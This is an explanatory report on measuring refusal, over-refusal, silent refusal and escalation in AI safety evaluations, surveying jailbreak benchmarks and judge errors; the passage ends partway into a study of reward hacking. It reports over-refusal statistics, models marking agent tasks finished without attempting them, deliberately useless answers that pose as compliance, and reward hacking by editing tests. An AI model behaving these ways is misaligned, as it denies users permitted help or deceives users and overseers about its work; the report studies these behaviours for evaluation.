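# Measuring refusal and escalation in safety evaluations of chat models, and handling uncategorised responses

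## What a safety evaluation counts

A safety evaluation of a chat model tests how the model handles requests that are harmful or only look harmful. Evaluators send the model a fixed set of prompts, sort its responses into categories such as "complied" or "refused", and publish the percentage in each category. AI companies print these percentages in the system cards that accompany new models, and academics and industry bodies use them to rank models. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025), for example, reports a "harmless response rate" of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 on requests that break the company's rules, against 97.27% for Claude Opus 4.

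Safety evaluations usually count responses. A response is whatever comes back from one attempt at one prompt, including an empty output or a notice that the provider has blocked the exchange. Evaluators assign each response to a class, called its outcome category. People can categorise a few hundred responses by hand. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) covered more than 7.1 million, and at that scale evaluators use a judge, a language model that reads another model's responses and assigns the categories.

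### From prompts to a percentage

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole evaluation in detail. MLCommons is an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, and this one measures how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The team ran about 12,000 public test prompts on twelve models. Within each of eleven hazard categories (violent crime, hate, privacy and so on), they kept the prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two models, ranked those by how many models had responded safely, and took the top 75. Two reviewers then chose 24 per category, for a total of 264 prompts. This procedure favours requests that most models handle well and a few do not, so the resulting rates apply to these 264 prompts and only loosely to hate or violent crime in general.

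The team sent each prompt to eight models, first as written and then rewritten with jailbreaks. A judge made up of several language models checked each response for a refusal, decoded any disguised text, and scored the response from 0 to 2 on two scales: how far it treats the hazardous act as acceptable, and how much practical help it gives. In nine of the eleven categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response "violating"; for privacy and sexual content, only the practical help score counts. The violation rate is the share of evaluated responses that were violating. It was 11.08% for the plain prompts, which works out to 234 of 2,112 responses, and 18.65% for the jailbreak versions.

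Neither figure is exact. When checked against human labels, the judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as violating and passed 16.4% of violating ones as safe. Those error rates cannot hold across the benchmark, because a judge with those rates would flag at least 37.9% of all responses and could not return an overall rate as low as 18.65%. The size of the error on the benchmark's responses is unclear, and Maple and colleagues advise against reading the absolute rates as precise.

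Many evaluations also try each prompt several times, because chat models pick their words partly at random and can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request, their strictest judge found at least one success for half of the requests. In an informal reading by hand, the share was closer to 42%.

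### Why harmful and harmless prompts are scored in opposite directions

The evaluator wants the model to comply with harmless prompts, where a refusal is an error, and to do something other than comply with harmful ones. A test with only one kind of prompt is therefore easy to pass for the wrong reason. Maple and colleagues write that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe," and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful prompts.

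*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with 250 safe prompts that borrow the vocabulary of unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from them by small edits. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) becomes one about killing a person. Llama 2, with the system prompt that Meta first supplied, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. It would not explain how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. The same refusal rate on the unsafe prompts would have been alarming because it was too low. A single rate over all 450 prompts would have combined correct refusals with mistaken ones.

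The name for the error on the harmless side is over-refusal. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, define it as refusing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible answer is possible. One of their examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The over-refusal rate is the share of responses to harmless prompts that are refusals, or in the notation of Al Hasan and Biswas

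P(refusal | benign prompt).

On the harmful side the usual headline figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to draw out harmful content that succeed. Here the unit of counting varies. Maple and colleagues count responses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that attack success rates generally count goals instead, a goal being the thing the attacker wants, such as help with a phishing website. Under the most generous version a goal succeeds if any one of the responses to it does, and the number of attempts then matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

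1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60% after 90 attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent, and some requests are harder than others, so the formula illustrates how repeated attempts raise the success rate but doesn't predict a given study's result. Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in a published comparison where one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring attack had 392 responses per goal in which to succeed, while the other had one.

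Findings conflict on whether one of the two rates can stand in for the other. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that rejected more toxic prompts also rejected more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models and found almost no relation (r = −0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. Part of the conflict probably comes from what each study counted as safe. Cui and colleagues counted only the rejection of toxic prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas also gave credit for harmless answers to them, so a model can do well on their measure with few refusals. The studies also tested different sets of models, which may explain some of the gap.

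Al Hasan and Biswas's results for individual models are a good argument for publishing both rates anyway. On the prompts from OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the benign ones and gave unsafe content on 0.30% of the toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the benign prompts but gave unsafe content on 29.71% of the toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did poorly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. Anthropic does report the two rates separately, and one can improve between versions of a model while the other worsens. In June 2026, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on tests of cyber-related requests to its coding tool, but also over-refused more.

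### The reject rate

The simplest published formula for a refusal rate is in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, an online collection that the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development hosts without vetting the entries. It goes by the name of reject rate:

Reject rate = rejected queries / total queries.

According to the entry, a rejected query is one where the model "explicitly refuses to provide an output", and the total is every input the model received during the evaluation. These definitions would be complete if the model always either answered in full or said "I can't help with that".

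Responses that do neither are hard to classify. The OECD entry cites *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) as background, but the benchmark uses a different rule. It counts as a refusal every response that lacks substantial content directly assisting with the unsafe instruction, even if the response opens with "Sure" and contains no refusing statement. If a model answers a request for a racist tweet with a paragraph on the history of Twitter, *SORRY-Bench* would count that as a refusal, but under the OECD wording it would not be one. The rules can also give opposite results when a response apologises, declines, and then supplies the instructions anyway. *SORRY-Bench* would count that response as fulfilment despite the explicit refusal.

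The reject rate formula also counts refusal and escalation in the same numerator. Escalation means that the model passes a decision or concern to a human or a higher authority, or directs the user to human help. It differs from refusal because a model can decline without telling anyone else, and it can call in a human while carrying on with the task. A commentary attached to the OECD entry describes the reject rate as a measure of how often a system defers decisions to a human or some other fallback.

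If the total covers all inputs, a query that timed out or returned gibberish stays in the denominator. It can hardly count as an explicit refusal, so each such failure slightly lowers the reject rate. Researchers do not always keep these cases in. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), a study of models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, excluded the minority of runs with unfinished reasoning from the next stage of sampling. Chouldechova and colleagues mention an earlier team that filtered out responses consisting solely of placeholder or end-of-text symbols, which its judge had marked as successful attacks. Maple and colleagues divide by "evaluated" responses, a total that can be smaller than the number collected.

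Sometimes an item is missing from the results with no reason given. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* page, which republishes results for a set of prompts that models ought to refuse, describes 939 prompts, shows results for 938, and lists its table as 100% complete. The missing prompt makes no practical difference, but it shows that a table listed as complete may cover only the items that remained.

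### A worked example

A fictional example illustrates these choices. Model A gives 200 responses, and each belongs to exactly one category.

| Outcome category | What belongs in it | Responses | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | The response does what the prompt asked | 80 | 40% |
| Explained refusal | The model or its provider declines and gives the user a reason, but raises the matter with nobody else | 40 | 20% |
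| Silent refusal | The model or its provider declines, without explaining this to the user or raising it with anyone | 20 | 10% |
| Escalated | The model passes the decision or concern to a human or higher authority, or directs the user to human help | 30 | 15% |
| Uncategorised | The labelling procedure could not place the response in any category above | 30 | 15% |

"Silent refusal" has no settled meaning in the research literature, and the table uses a working definition. It covers a bare "I can't help with that", which gives the user no reason, and an empty reply when the provider has withheld the answer. A response that both refuses and escalates counts only as "escalated". This keeps the categories from overlapping, but the 60 responses in the two refusal rows may not include every refusal.

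An all-response rate divides a category's count by the total number of responses collected. Model A's all-response rate is 30/200, or 15%, for escalation and 20/200, or 10%, for silent refusal.

The OECD formula can give model A different reject rates for the same responses and the same total, depending on which responses count as rejections. The 40 explained refusals qualify, which makes 20%. The rate stays at 20% if the silent refusals are all empty replies, but rises to 30% if they all contain an explicit "no". Escalated responses that also decline could count too, and including all 30 would raise the rate from 30% to 45%.

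Every percentage of this kind depends on three decisions: how to define what counts, how to label the responses, and what denominator to use. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the published success rates of other researchers' attacks, and they attributed this partly to the lack of a standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some researchers count an attack as successful if the model does not explicitly refuse, others require a real attempt at an answer, and others require an answer that fulfils the harmful purpose.

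Labelling means applying the definition to actual responses, and it can affect the results more than anything else. Nguyen and colleagues tried an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A check that counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success found 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. A language model that also checked whether the response was specific and convincing found 4, or 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the three models themselves, and 31 were translations of the request back into English, which neither refused the request nor helped with it.

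The denominator is the total number of responses that a count is divided by to give a rate. For model A, it has so far been all 200 responses, including the 30 that nobody could categorise. An evaluator who left out those 30 would publish higher rates for every other category from the same data.

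## Refusals, and refusals that are silent

Model A's table has one row for explained refusals and another for silent ones, but some responses don't fit clearly into either. A model can withhold what the user asked for without saying "no", and the company that runs the model can stop a request before the model writes anything. An evaluator counting refusals has to decide which of these to include.

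### From a plain "no" to a partial answer

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models will help people get round indefensible rules, such as censorship by an illegitimate government or a workplace rule that an employer changed retroactively. They had a language model write 1,290 requests for help in breaking a rule, including 209 controls in which the rule was fair and properly applied. They sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, and a judge assigned each response to one of three types:

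- Helps: the response contains concrete advice that the user could follow to get round the rule.
- Hard refusal: the model declines with minimal engagement and does not address the user's particular situation.
- Deflection: the model writes something substantial, such as sympathy, alternatives or general information, but the user still can't do what they asked about.

The models helped with 24.6% of the requests about indefensible rules and 4.2% of the controls. Pattison and colleagues count both hard refusals and deflections in their headline result that models refused 75.4% of the requests about indefensible rules. That percentage is a share of 19,430 responses, and the "N=14650" printed beside it in the abstract is the number of refusals. Some of the requests called for information that is dangerous in itself, which could be a separate reason to refuse. The models still refused 59.6% of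 the other requests.

The 75.4% refusal rate includes both hard refusals and deflections, and the mix affects how it compares with other studies' rates. The judge recorded that 56.5% of the refusals considered the reasons for breaking the rule, whereas a hard refusal doesn't address the user's situation. If the judge applied both definitions consistently, more than half of the refusals were deflections, and an evaluator who counted only hard refusals would have reported a rate of about 33% at most. That ceiling is rough and may be too low, because the judge tended to record engagement where human reviewers did not.

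Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, use five types instead of three: direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance means giving general information that the user can't act on, without any phrase like "I'm sorry, I cannot". They write that this creates "an illusion of compliance", and they group it with the refusals when designing their user study.

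Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, use "partial compliance" differently. A response partially complies if it delivers a recognisable part of what the user requested, and they count it towards compliance. They treat general information offered in place of the requested output as non-compliance, even if the user finds it helpful. Like *SORRY-Bench*, they judge a response only by what it delivers. For non-compliant responses, they also record the reason the model gives and how it words the refusal, including whether it apologises or offers an alternative.

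The table below applies the three sets of definitions to an invented request for a phishing email.

| Response | Pattison and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Hard refusal | Non-compliance | Direct refusal |
| "I can't write this, because people could lose money to it." | Hard refusal | Non-compliance | Explanation-based refusal |
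| "I can't write this, but here is how to spot a phishing email", followed by the advice | Deflection | Non-compliance | Redirection |
| A general paragraph on why phishing works, with no email and no "no" | Deflection | Non-compliance | Partial compliance |
| The first half of a usable email | Helps | Partial compliance | No clear match |
| The whole email | Helps | Full compliance | Full compliance |

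These differences in definition can make results seem to conflict, such as a finding that deflection is common and Li and colleagues' finding that 90% of non-compliant responses contained an explicit refusal. In Li and colleagues' study, 39% of the non-compliant responses also supplied a substantive alternative, and Pattison and colleagues would probably call many of those deflections. The studies also used different prompts. Li and colleagues used plainly harmful requests, while Pattison and colleagues wrote sympathetic ones, which models may turn down more gently.

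How a model declines a request can also depend on the language of the prompt. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of political requests, reports that models that don't comply in English typically refuse explicitly. In Chinese, they are much more likely to direct the user to official channels or give a heavily qualified response without refusing outright. A count of explicit refusals would therefore understate how often models withhold political help in Chinese.

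Model A's table has no row for deflection, so each deflection has to be classified under another category. A deflection that explains why the requested help is being withheld is an explained refusal. One that refers the user to a lawyer or a helpline is an escalation. One that changes the subject without acknowledging it is a silent refusal under the working definition, even if it runs to several paragraphs. A judge that looks only for short or empty replies will miss these silent refusals.

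### Four kinds of silence

Besides unacknowledged deflections, at least four other events could reasonably be called silent refusals. In the table, "scorer" means the person, judge or simple program that assigns the outcome category.

| Event | What the user sees | What a scorer sees | Does the working definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare refusal | A "no" without a reason | A refusal that is easy to recognise, although the scorer has to check separately for a reason | Yes, unless the response also directs the user to human help |
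| A block by the provider, with no text from the model | An empty reply, an error or a standard notice | No text to judge, and perhaps a status code | Yes, unless the notice gives a reason |
| A task that the model marks as finished without attempting it | A sign that the work is done, with nothing behind it | A submission that fails, much as it would if the model lacked the skill | Yes, if the model chose not to do the task and didn't say so |
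| An answer that looks compliant but is deliberately useless | A full and apparently serious answer | Compliance, unless the scorer can tell that the content is wrong | Yes in principle, but the scorer will usually record "complied" |

A scorer can recognise a bare refusal from the text alone, but it needs the provider's status codes to recognise a block and the record of what the model did to recognise an unattempted task. Recognising a deliberately useless answer may require an expert in the subject or access to the model's internal workings. Published silent refusal rates will therefore tend to reflect mostly bare refusals and blocks, even if the evaluator's definition is broader.

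### Bare refusals

The best figures on bare refusals come from Li and colleagues, who sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and collected 3,200 responses. The models complied fully with 17% of the prompts and partially with 4%. A safety filter blocked another 2%. In the remaining 77% of cases, the model replied but did not do what the user asked.

Li and colleagues sorted only the non-compliant replies, which were 77% of all responses, by reason. In 70% of these replies the model gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request would cause. In 6% it cited its rules or guidelines, and in 1% it claimed to be unable to do the task. The remaining 23% gave no reason, so bare refusals made up about 18% of all responses (0.23 × 0.77).

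Neither figure includes the blocked requests. Li and colleagues describe a block as "in some ways a maximally bare refusal", but their taxonomy classifies what the model writes, and a blocked request produces no text. Together, blocks and bare refusals make up about 20% of all responses, or 25% of all refusals.

These figures don't exactly match the working definition of silent refusal. Li and colleagues label a refusal as bare if it contains no substantive reason, and they ignore phrases like "As an AI", so "As an AI, I cannot fulfill this request" is bare. Because the label depends only on the reason, a response that declines without one and then suggests a crisis line is also bare, though it would be under "escalated" in model A's table. The 18% is therefore probably a slight overestimate of silent refusals of this type.

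Older and newer models also differ widely, which the average does not show. Three of the older models in the study gave mostly bare refusals: GPT-4o (92% of its refusals), Llama-3.1-8B (77%) and Llama-3.1-70B (68%). If each model contributed a similar number of refusals, the average for the 13 models other than these three would be only about 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. The bare "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" seems to come mainly from earlier models, so an evaluator could change the overall figure considerably by selecting different models.

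A missing reason matters to users as well as evaluators. Li and colleagues report that, in an earlier user study by Zheng and colleagues, people viewed unexplained refusals more negatively than responses that gave safe general information and withheld the dangerous details. Giving a reason isn't always better, though. Li and colleagues worry that moral criticism could shame users already in distress, and they found that about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm criticised the request. A model's rate of silent refusals could therefore fall because it lectures people more often.

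### Blocks by the provider

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, distinguishes three layers at which a refusal can happen. The provider may run an input filter, a separate classifier that stops a request before or during generation. If the request passes that filter, the model may write a refusal. Finally, the provider may run an output filter that withholds what the model has written.

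Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks to six models, once each. Status codes from each provider's API (the interface other programs use to access a model) indicated which layer had acted. Two judges labelled each response a model wrote, and it counted as a refusal only if both called it one. Claude Opus 5 was the only model with a substantial share of blocks. The table gives its results on three of the benchmarks and on the full set of prompts. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject contain harmless prompts that look harmful, and HarmBench contains harmful prompts.

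| Prompts | Blocked by the input filter | Refused in writing by Opus 5 | Total | Filter's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard (1,319) | 17.4% | 6.2% | 23.6% | 74% |
| FalseReject (1,187) | 13.0% | 15.7% | 28.7% | 45% |
| HarmBench (191) | 34.6% | 59.7% | 94.3% | 37% |
| All 7,664 prompts | 10.4% | 10.3% | 20.7% | 50% |

Anthropic's filter caused about three quarters of Opus 5's apparent over-refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. Across all the prompts, the filter blocked 794 and the model refused 790. The other five models had far fewer blocks: 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a few dozen or fewer for each of the two Gemini models, and none at the input stage for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Output filters accounted for only four cases in total.

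Leaving out the blocks would change how Opus 5 compares with the other models. It had the lowest written refusal rate of the six on OR-Bench-Hard, so it would look the least prone to over-refusal. With the blocks included, its rate was the third highest, behind Haiku 4.5 (32.8%) and GPT-5 mini (25.9%). Opus 5 also had the lowest written refusal rate on HarmBench, so an evaluator who counted only written refusals might conclude that it was the least safe of the six, although the filter and the model together stopped at least 94% of the harmful requests.

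Which figure to use depends on the evaluation's purpose. A test of the whole product should include the blocks, because a user who gets no answer has little reason to care which layer was responsible. A researcher studying what the model learned in training needs to count the written refusals separately. Jordan was testing whether an earlier turn in a conversation changes a model's willingness to comply, and excluded the blocks from that analysis because nothing said in the conversation can influence them.

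Comparing models from different sources makes the layers harder to separate. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines five evaluations and distinguishes API refusals from refusals by the model. The index is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to simulate what a motivated attacker could do, because an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But it means that only the proprietary models' refusal rates can include requests blocked by a filter, so a higher score alone doesn't show that a proprietary model's developer trained it to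 refuse more reliably.

A similar difficulty arises in *RefusalBench*, a 2026 benchmark of biological research prompts. Under the strict definition, 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the same safety-policy code, which the researchers attribute to how they accessed the models rather than to the models' weights.

When a block occurs, some providers might return nothing or a bare error, and others a notice that the request broke a particular rule. Under the working definition, a notice that gives a reason is an explained refusal, even though the model didn't write it. An evaluator using an API may also receive a status code that users of the same company's app never see, so to count silent blocks correctly, the evaluator has to record what reaches the user.

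### Tasks marked as finished

A model can also refuse silently when it works as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps using tools. Many agent evaluations include a "submit" tool, which the model calls when it has finished. In a case study, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes how models sometimes call this tool without doing the task.

A program that grades only the submission will give this a zero. In a test of ability, the zero makes the model look less capable than it is. In a test of whether the model will carry out harmful tasks, the zero looks like a safe result, and evaluators may not notice that the model told its user the work was complete.

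The working definition covers such a case only if the model was declining. A model may also submit early because it misread the instructions or ran out of ideas, and the submission looks the same. The model's written reasoning can help if it includes something like an objection to the task. Evaluators can also give the model equally difficult tasks without the objectionable element. If it regularly completes those and submits the others untouched, refusal is a much more likely explanation than lack of skill. If the model states its objection in a final message to the user, the refusal counts as explained, whatever the submit tool recorded.

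### Deliberately useless answers

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) studies models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are subtly wrong or otherwise harmless in practice. For example, a model asked for dangerous instructions might confidently list steps that wouldn't work. All the output-based jailbreak detectors tested misclassified these answers as successful attacks, although the attacker had gained nothing useful.

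This is different from partial compliance as Zheng and colleagues define it, because the model supplies false details instead of giving vague but true information that an attentive user can see is incomplete. It is also different from an honest mistake, but the two are hard to tell apart from the answer alone. Panfilov and colleagues had more success with probes, simple classifiers that they trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing a response). Outside evaluators of proprietary models usually can't use probes because they don't have access to those activations.

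The working definition covers these answers, because the model withholds what the user asked for, conceals this, and tells nobody else. In practice, though, they end up in the "complied" row. Suppose that 8 of model A's 80 "complied" responses were deliberately useless. The true number of silent refusals would be 28 instead of 20, and the compliance rate would be 36% instead of 40%. On harmful prompts, these errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. They also hide a willingness to deceive users, which a developer would presumably want to know about.

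### Leaving the conversation

A model can also withdraw by ending the exchange. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left the Chat*, gave models several ways to leave, including calling a tool or writing a set phrase. When models continued real conversations, they left without a corresponding refusal in 0 to 13% of continuations, depending on the model and the method. The paper also introduces BailBench, a synthetic dataset of situations in which some models leave. A model's refusal rate on BailBench did not appear to predict how often it left.

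Evaluators who let models end a conversation should therefore count exits separately from refusals, because a model that answers the question and then leaves has complied. If the model leaves without answering or giving a reason, its exit fits the working definition of a silent refusal. An evaluator who reads only the text of the reply may record that exit as an empty response and mistake it for a technical failure.

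### Two silent refusal rates

Once the evaluator has decided which responses are silent refusals, there are two natural ways to express their number. One is the all-response rate, which for model A is 10%. The other is the conditional rate,

silent refusals / (explained refusals + silent refusals),

which is 20/60, or about 33%. The all-response rate answers the question of how often someone who sends prompts like these will get an unexplained refusal. The conditional rate answers the question of how often the model or its provider fails to give a reason when it refuses. If no refusals are missing from the count, the two are linked by

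all-response rate = refusal rate × conditional rate.

For model A, that is 30% × 33.3% = 10%.

The two rates can move in opposite directions. If a new version of model A refused only 10 of the 200 prompts but gave no reason for 8 of them, its all-response rate would fall from 10% to 4%, so users would encounter fewer silent refusals. But its conditional rate would rise from 33% to 80%, so users who were refused would be much less likely to learn why. A developer could truthfully publish the all-response rate as an improvement even though the conditional rate had got worse.

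Li and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of two models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 8% of the prompts, so it refused at most 92%. It gave no reason in 77% of its refusals, so these bare refusals made up at most about 71% of its responses. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode on, complied with 38% of the prompts and gave no reason in 9% of its refusals, so bare refusals made up under 6% of its responses. As a share of refusals, bare refusals were about nine times as common for Llama-3.1-8B as for Qwen3-32B. The gap is larger as a share of all responses because Llama-3.1-8B also refused more often.

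The conditional rate also depends on which responses its denominator includes. Model A's count of 60 refusals excludes all 30 escalated responses. If the model also declined the request in all 30, it refused 90 times, and the silent share falls from 33% to 22%.

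## Escalation to a human, and how its rate is defined

Model A's escalation rate of 15% could cover any mix of three different acts:

- Handing over a decision: the model doesn't settle the request itself and passes it to a supervisor, a reviewer or some other authority.
- Reporting a problem: the model tells someone that something is wrong, such as a faulty test, and may carry on with the task.
- Directing a user to human help: the model urges a person in danger to contact a crisis line, a doctor or a friend. No human learns of the danger unless the user gets in touch.

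Researchers usually study these acts separately and count them differently, so a 15% rate for one can't be compared with a 15% rate for another. Some papers also use "escalation" to mean severity escalation, which is unrelated to bringing in a human and occurs when a response is more harmful than the prompt it answers.

### Handing over a decision

*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tests whether models can tell when a workplace request should go to someone with more authority. It has 600 scenarios built from public records such as aviation accident reports, each with a request from a superior or colleague. Every request appears in four wordings (neutral, urgent, backed by authority, and appealing to team spirit), which makes 2,400 cases. Each case has one correct label: cooperate, refuse or escalate.

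Whether the model should refuse or escalate depends on the authority of the person whose role it plays. In one scenario, a chief pilot tells a company pilot to fly passengers at night in a type of aircraft for which he hasn't completed the required night training. The correct label is "refuse", because the pilot knows he lacks the training and has the authority to turn down the flight. If only someone higher up could settle the matter, the correct label would be "escalate". People find these distinctions fairly easy. Three annotators independently labelled 600 of the cases, and their majority answer matched the official label 96% of the time.

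Eight models judged the cases in three set-ups. In the simplest, a single agent reads the case and answers with one word. In the single-specialist set-up, a specialist assesses the request for rule violations, hidden harm and the need for oversight, and a final responder then uses this advice to decide. In role-specialised deliberation, three specialists each assess one of these concerns. If they disagree, they see each other's advice and can revise their own before the final responder decides.

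The over-escalation rate measures how often a model passes on a case that it should have settled itself:

over-escalation rate = (cooperate and refuse cases that the model escalated) / (all cooperate and refuse cases).

The formula excludes cases that should go to a human, so the rate is not a share of all 2,400 cases. Sheshanarayana and Magar describe the three labels as evenly balanced, which would put about 1,600 cases in the denominator, but the published rates fit 1,620 better. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-agent rate of 7.16% is 116/1,620. No whole number of escalations out of 1,600 gives that rate, since 114 gives 7.13% and 115 gives 7.19%. All 16 rates for the two simpler set-ups fit 1,620. Four of the eight rates for role-specialised deliberation need a slightly smaller total, such as 122/1,619 for Llama-3.1-8B, probably because a few outputs are missing.

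Dividing by all 2,400 cases instead would lower every rate by about a third:

| Set-up | Average over-escalation rate, as published | The same escalations as a share of all 2,400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3.79% | 2.6% |
| Single specialist | 15.75% | 10.6% |
| Role-specialised deliberation | 28.27% | 19.1% |

Role-specialised deliberation over-escalates about seven times as often as a single agent in both columns. The published rate is the chance that a model escalates a case it should have settled. The other column gives the share of all cases in this workload that reach a human unnecessarily, which depends on the mix of cases. Both measures exclude the cases that the model was right to escalate, so neither is its overall escalation rate.

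The refusal discrimination index looks only at cases whose correct label is "refuse":

refusal discrimination index = (refuse cases that the model refused − refuse cases that it escalated) / (all refuse cases).

The measure is 1 if the model refuses all the relevant cases and −1 if it escalates them all. All 24 published values fit a denominator of 808, which leaves 812 cases for "cooperate" and 780 for "escalate".

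When a model should have refused a request, escalating it subtracts from the score but carrying it out adds nothing, so the index penalises caution more than compliance. Llama-3.1-8B, as a single agent, scored 0.50. It made only two unnecessary escalations, so it must have carried out roughly 400 of the 808 requests that it should have refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.27 in role-specialised deliberation because it escalated more of these requests than it refused. But it was right 96% of the time when it cooperated, so at most 31 of its decisions to cooperate can have been wrong, and most employers would presumably prefer it to Llama despite its lower score.

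Role-specialised deliberation seems to raise over-escalation partly because one specialist's recommendation to escalate can outweigh the other two specialists' recommendations. Mistral Small followed a lone recommendation to escalate 69.8% of the time, but a lone recommendation to cooperate only 0.2% of the time. Removing the oversight specialist cut Phi-4's over-escalation rate from 41.85% to 22.65%. For most models, a majority vote of the specialists also escalated less often than the final responder, although that comparison excludes cases without a majority (491 of 2,400 for Qwen-2.5-7B).

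The 28.27% figure reflects this design, in which every specialist looks for reasons not to cooperate. It also combines widely different results across models, from 0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 56.05% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model went through each set-up only once.

### Why a high escalation rate is not good in itself

A model can escalate too often, even though escalation seems cautious. Each escalation takes up someone's time and delays the work, and a model that escalates everything saves no labour. A very low rate can also be a problem. In *DiscernBench*, a model that never escalated would have an over-escalation rate of 0% but would get all 780 "escalate" cases wrong. The three models with the lowest single-agent over-escalation rates (0%, 0% and 0.12%) also had the three lowest accuracies, between 41% and 51%.

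DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when escalating is worth the cost. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right about a case. If it acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. If it escalates, the cost is the human's time. Escalating is cheaper when

p < 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error).

In a workplace where an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the threshold for acting is a 75% chance of being right. A model that has an 80% chance of being right on every case should then act on all of them. In a workplace where an error is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 90% and the same model should escalate every case. The ideal escalation rate for the same model and cases is therefore 0% in the first workplace and 100% in the second.

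DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then measured the thresholds that eight models apply in practice. The models predicted real human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. Each case came with a hint from a simple statistical model and the hint's stated accuracy. By varying the stated accuracy, they could estimate the point at which a model escalates half the time.

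That point was 53% for GPT-5-mini, which acted on its predictions even when they were little better than chance. For GPT-5-nano, from the same family, it was 91%. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, meaning the line fitted to their results stayed above a 50% escalation rate even at perfect accuracy. Model size did not predict the threshold. Any of these thresholds could suit some employer, depending on its costs.

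Most of the models misjudged their own accuracy, so the escalation rate alone doesn't show whether a model escalates out of caution or because it underestimates its accuracy. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, was overconfident in its predictions but still escalated most of them.

Both models made the lower-cost choice more often when the prompt stated that an error costs four times as much as an escalation and they had more room to reason. GPT-5-mini made that choice in 87.1% of cases, up from 64.7%, and Qwen3.5-9B in 78.8%, up from 62.0%. Either change alone had almost no effect on Qwen3.5-9B. An escalation rate measured without stated costs may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will behave in a company that states them.

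The study also shows how upstream refusals can affect an escalation rate. Because of content filters, GPT-5-mini has no results for a task about film preferences, and neither GPT-5 model has results for a set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. A blocked case is neither an action nor an escalation, and here the whole dataset is left out of the affected model's denominator. The six remaining models escalated between 68% and 98% of the dilemmas when given the hint. If the researchers had averaged each model's escalation rate over the datasets it completed, the GPT-5 models would probably have had lower averages because the dilemmas were missing from them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju avoid this problem by reporting the dilemmas separately. GPT-5-mini's threshold is still based on three main tasks, while the other models' thresholds are based on four.

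### Reporting a problem

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) studied how coding agents report problems. Reward hacking means passing the tests without solving the problem, for example by editing the test file or writing the expected answers into the program. Gomez chose nine programming problems with faulty tests, most of which rejected some correct solutions. Each of eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition, giving 45 episodes per model per condition.

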